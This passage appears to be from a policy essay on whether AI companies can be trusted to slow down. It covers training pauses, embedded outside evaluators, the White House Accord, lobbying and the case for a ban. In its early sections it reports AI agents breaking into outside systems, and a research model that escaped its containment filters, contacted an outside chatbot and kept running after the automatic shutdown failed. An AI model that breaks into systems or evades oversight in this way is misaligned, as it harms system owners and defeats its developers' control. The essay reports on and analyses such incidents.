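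Anthropic took longer to acknowledge a pause. On 14 August it said that pausing its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after its agents broke into outside systems. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and they could not return to their old jobs until their teams met certain security targets, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both statements can be true, because the August one concerned the models' capabilities and the pauses concerned faulty test environments, but outsiders who relied on the first would have got the wrong impression.

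OpenAI paused training in September after a research model found a gap in the filters that kept it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. It now says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to EconoTimes' account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

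OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence of restraint. The model was finished, and no law stopped OpenAI from selling it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI also had a political reason to look responsible, since the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, but it could have done so without giving up a product launch.

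The halts show that a company will sometimes accept losses for safety after something has gone wrong. They provide little evidence about whether it would stop for years because of a danger that had not yet appeared. The September halt lasted 11 days, and a ten-year halt would be more than 300 times as long. Anthropic's decision in February is better evidence, because the company gave up its promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

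OpenAI also decides which incidents to disclose, and an internal Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreements. In June, one of its agents got around the restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website, but the company did not tell the authorities until September. Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates AI systems, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into an American government website. OpenAI had not confirmed this by late September. Voluntary disclosure is useful, but outsiders cannot tell how much it leaves out.

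### What the companies want from legislators

A company that wanted help resisting its own incentives would support laws that bind it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

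OpenAI's public position has since changed. In September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for compulsory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, including one to set up a system for approving independent assessors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) admits that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills, and says it reconsidered because AI had become so much more capable. He also concedes that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, says that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any major reinforcement learning run.

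This is a substantial change against the company's short-term interest. But supporting regulation in general is easy, and companies do most of their lobbying over details such as who qualifies as an assessor and who may stop a training run. Lehane also promises to build standards with other laboratories "with or without government support". If those standards came first, legislators might well copy them into law, and the companies would then be regulated by rules they had written themselves.

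### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

In the autumn, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, a partial remedy for the conflict of interest. Six people from METR now have nearly that level of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions.

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, and in November the company signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but wrote that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found that the programme's access was much more restricted than Altman had promised.

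Each group has a limited task. Six people from Apollo are to spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they planned to ask whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when employees use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

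Apollo was soon in a dispute with OpenAI over access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps too much for it to reach a conclusion. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had taken the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). The public heard about the dispute partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. That right is valuable, but it does not give Apollo any more access.

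The agreements leave OpenAI in control in other ways. It can redact confidential information from the evaluators' reports and ask them to delay publication. Some redaction is sensible, since a report might reveal how to break into the company's systems or copy its methods. But the company decides what is confidential. If an evaluator finds that a model is dangerous, only OpenAI can halt it.

Who pays the auditors also matters, because auditors who depend on a company for their income have a reason to please it. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as just under the limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund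 and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It still depends on them for access, and a company that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time. Goodfire has a different conflict, because Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is one of its investors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disclosing conflicts of interest and settling disputes, but the company chose the assessors and negotiated the terms with each.

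The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, adds some government pressure for outside checks. OpenAI presents its evaluator programme as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. In December the White House said six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

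The accord makes it more embarrassing for a company to have no auditor, and common standards would make audits easier to compare. But the companies would still hire the auditors, as the Gujarat factories did. The commitments are also voluntary, so an auditor would have no legal power to stop a training run, and a company could abandon the accord just as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause. Government could correct much of this without a ban. It could assign the auditors, pay them from an industry levy, recheck their work and give a regulator the power to act on their findings.

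### Whether calls for a slowdown are self-serving

Some critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger for profit. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that Dario Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied this. According to TechSpot, Huang said in September 2026 that laboratories that can't control their systems should shut down.

AI companies could benefit from a slowdown. Firms that already have good models and millions of customers would keep their lead while newcomers waited. Large companies can also afford expensive safety requirements more easily than small ones. And slowing down may cost less than it seems to, because chips that are not training a new model can serve customers instead. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that when Altman raised the idea of a joint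 pause with rival laboratories, OpenAI was so short of computing that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan.

Some of the evidence points the other way. Lehane wants the national rules to apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems and to exempt startups, so the rules seem poorly suited to crushing small competitors. Huang's challenge assumes that a company that really feared AI would stop, but such a company might continue because it thinks stopping alone would only give the lead to someone worse. Huang also had a financial interest of his own, as a seller of chips.

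A selfish proposal can still be a good one. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from laws that require them, and the alarms still save lives. Whether a proposal is selfish matters less than whether the company would accept limits that outsiders could check and enforce, even when it was behind its competitors. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together. This is promising, but it leaves open how slow the pace would be and who would set it.

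Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. King and Lenox noticed a similar obstacle in the chemical industry, where antitrust law limited how far the trade association could punish its members. Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because a cartel could use safety as an excuse to raise prices. But even companies that sincerely want to slow down together may need the government to permit and supervise their agreement.

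### From distrust to a ban

Distrust of AI companies is a strong argument for having someone else make the rules, but it doesn't settle what those rules should be. Airlines and drug companies also profit from cutting corners while other people bear the risk, so governments inspect aircraft, test medicines and ban particular products that fail. They have not banned flying or medicine altogether, because regulators can usually tell a safe aircraft or drug from a dangerous one.

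Someone who distrusts AI companies could therefore support Marcus's agency or Aguirre's conditional rule and still oppose a lasting ban. The agency would need penalties large enough to deter violations. If a company gains $2 billion by breaking a rule and has a 25% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $8 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. No fine imposed afterwards would work for a violation that might end in extinction, so a regulator would need the power to halt a training run before anything went wrong.

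Distrust of AI companies justifies a ban only if no regulator could make the technology safe enough. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that none could. But if they are right, a perfectly honest company would be almost as dangerous as a greedy one, so their case hardly depends on distrust. If controlling AI is possible but expensive, a regulator that made every company pay for it might be enough.

Distrust of AI companies supports a ban most strongly when regulators have to rely on evidence that only the companies can produce, since a company could choose which tests to report. This problem favours limits on computing, which inspectors can check for themselves, over rules that require judgments about safety. It is also a good reason to keep the limits strict until regulators can check the companies' evidence too, and a reason to relax them after that.

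People who want a ban because they distrust whoever builds superintelligence have to apply it to governments as well as companies, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. A law that stopped OpenAI and Google but exempted military laboratories would remove the profit motive and leave the rivalry between states.
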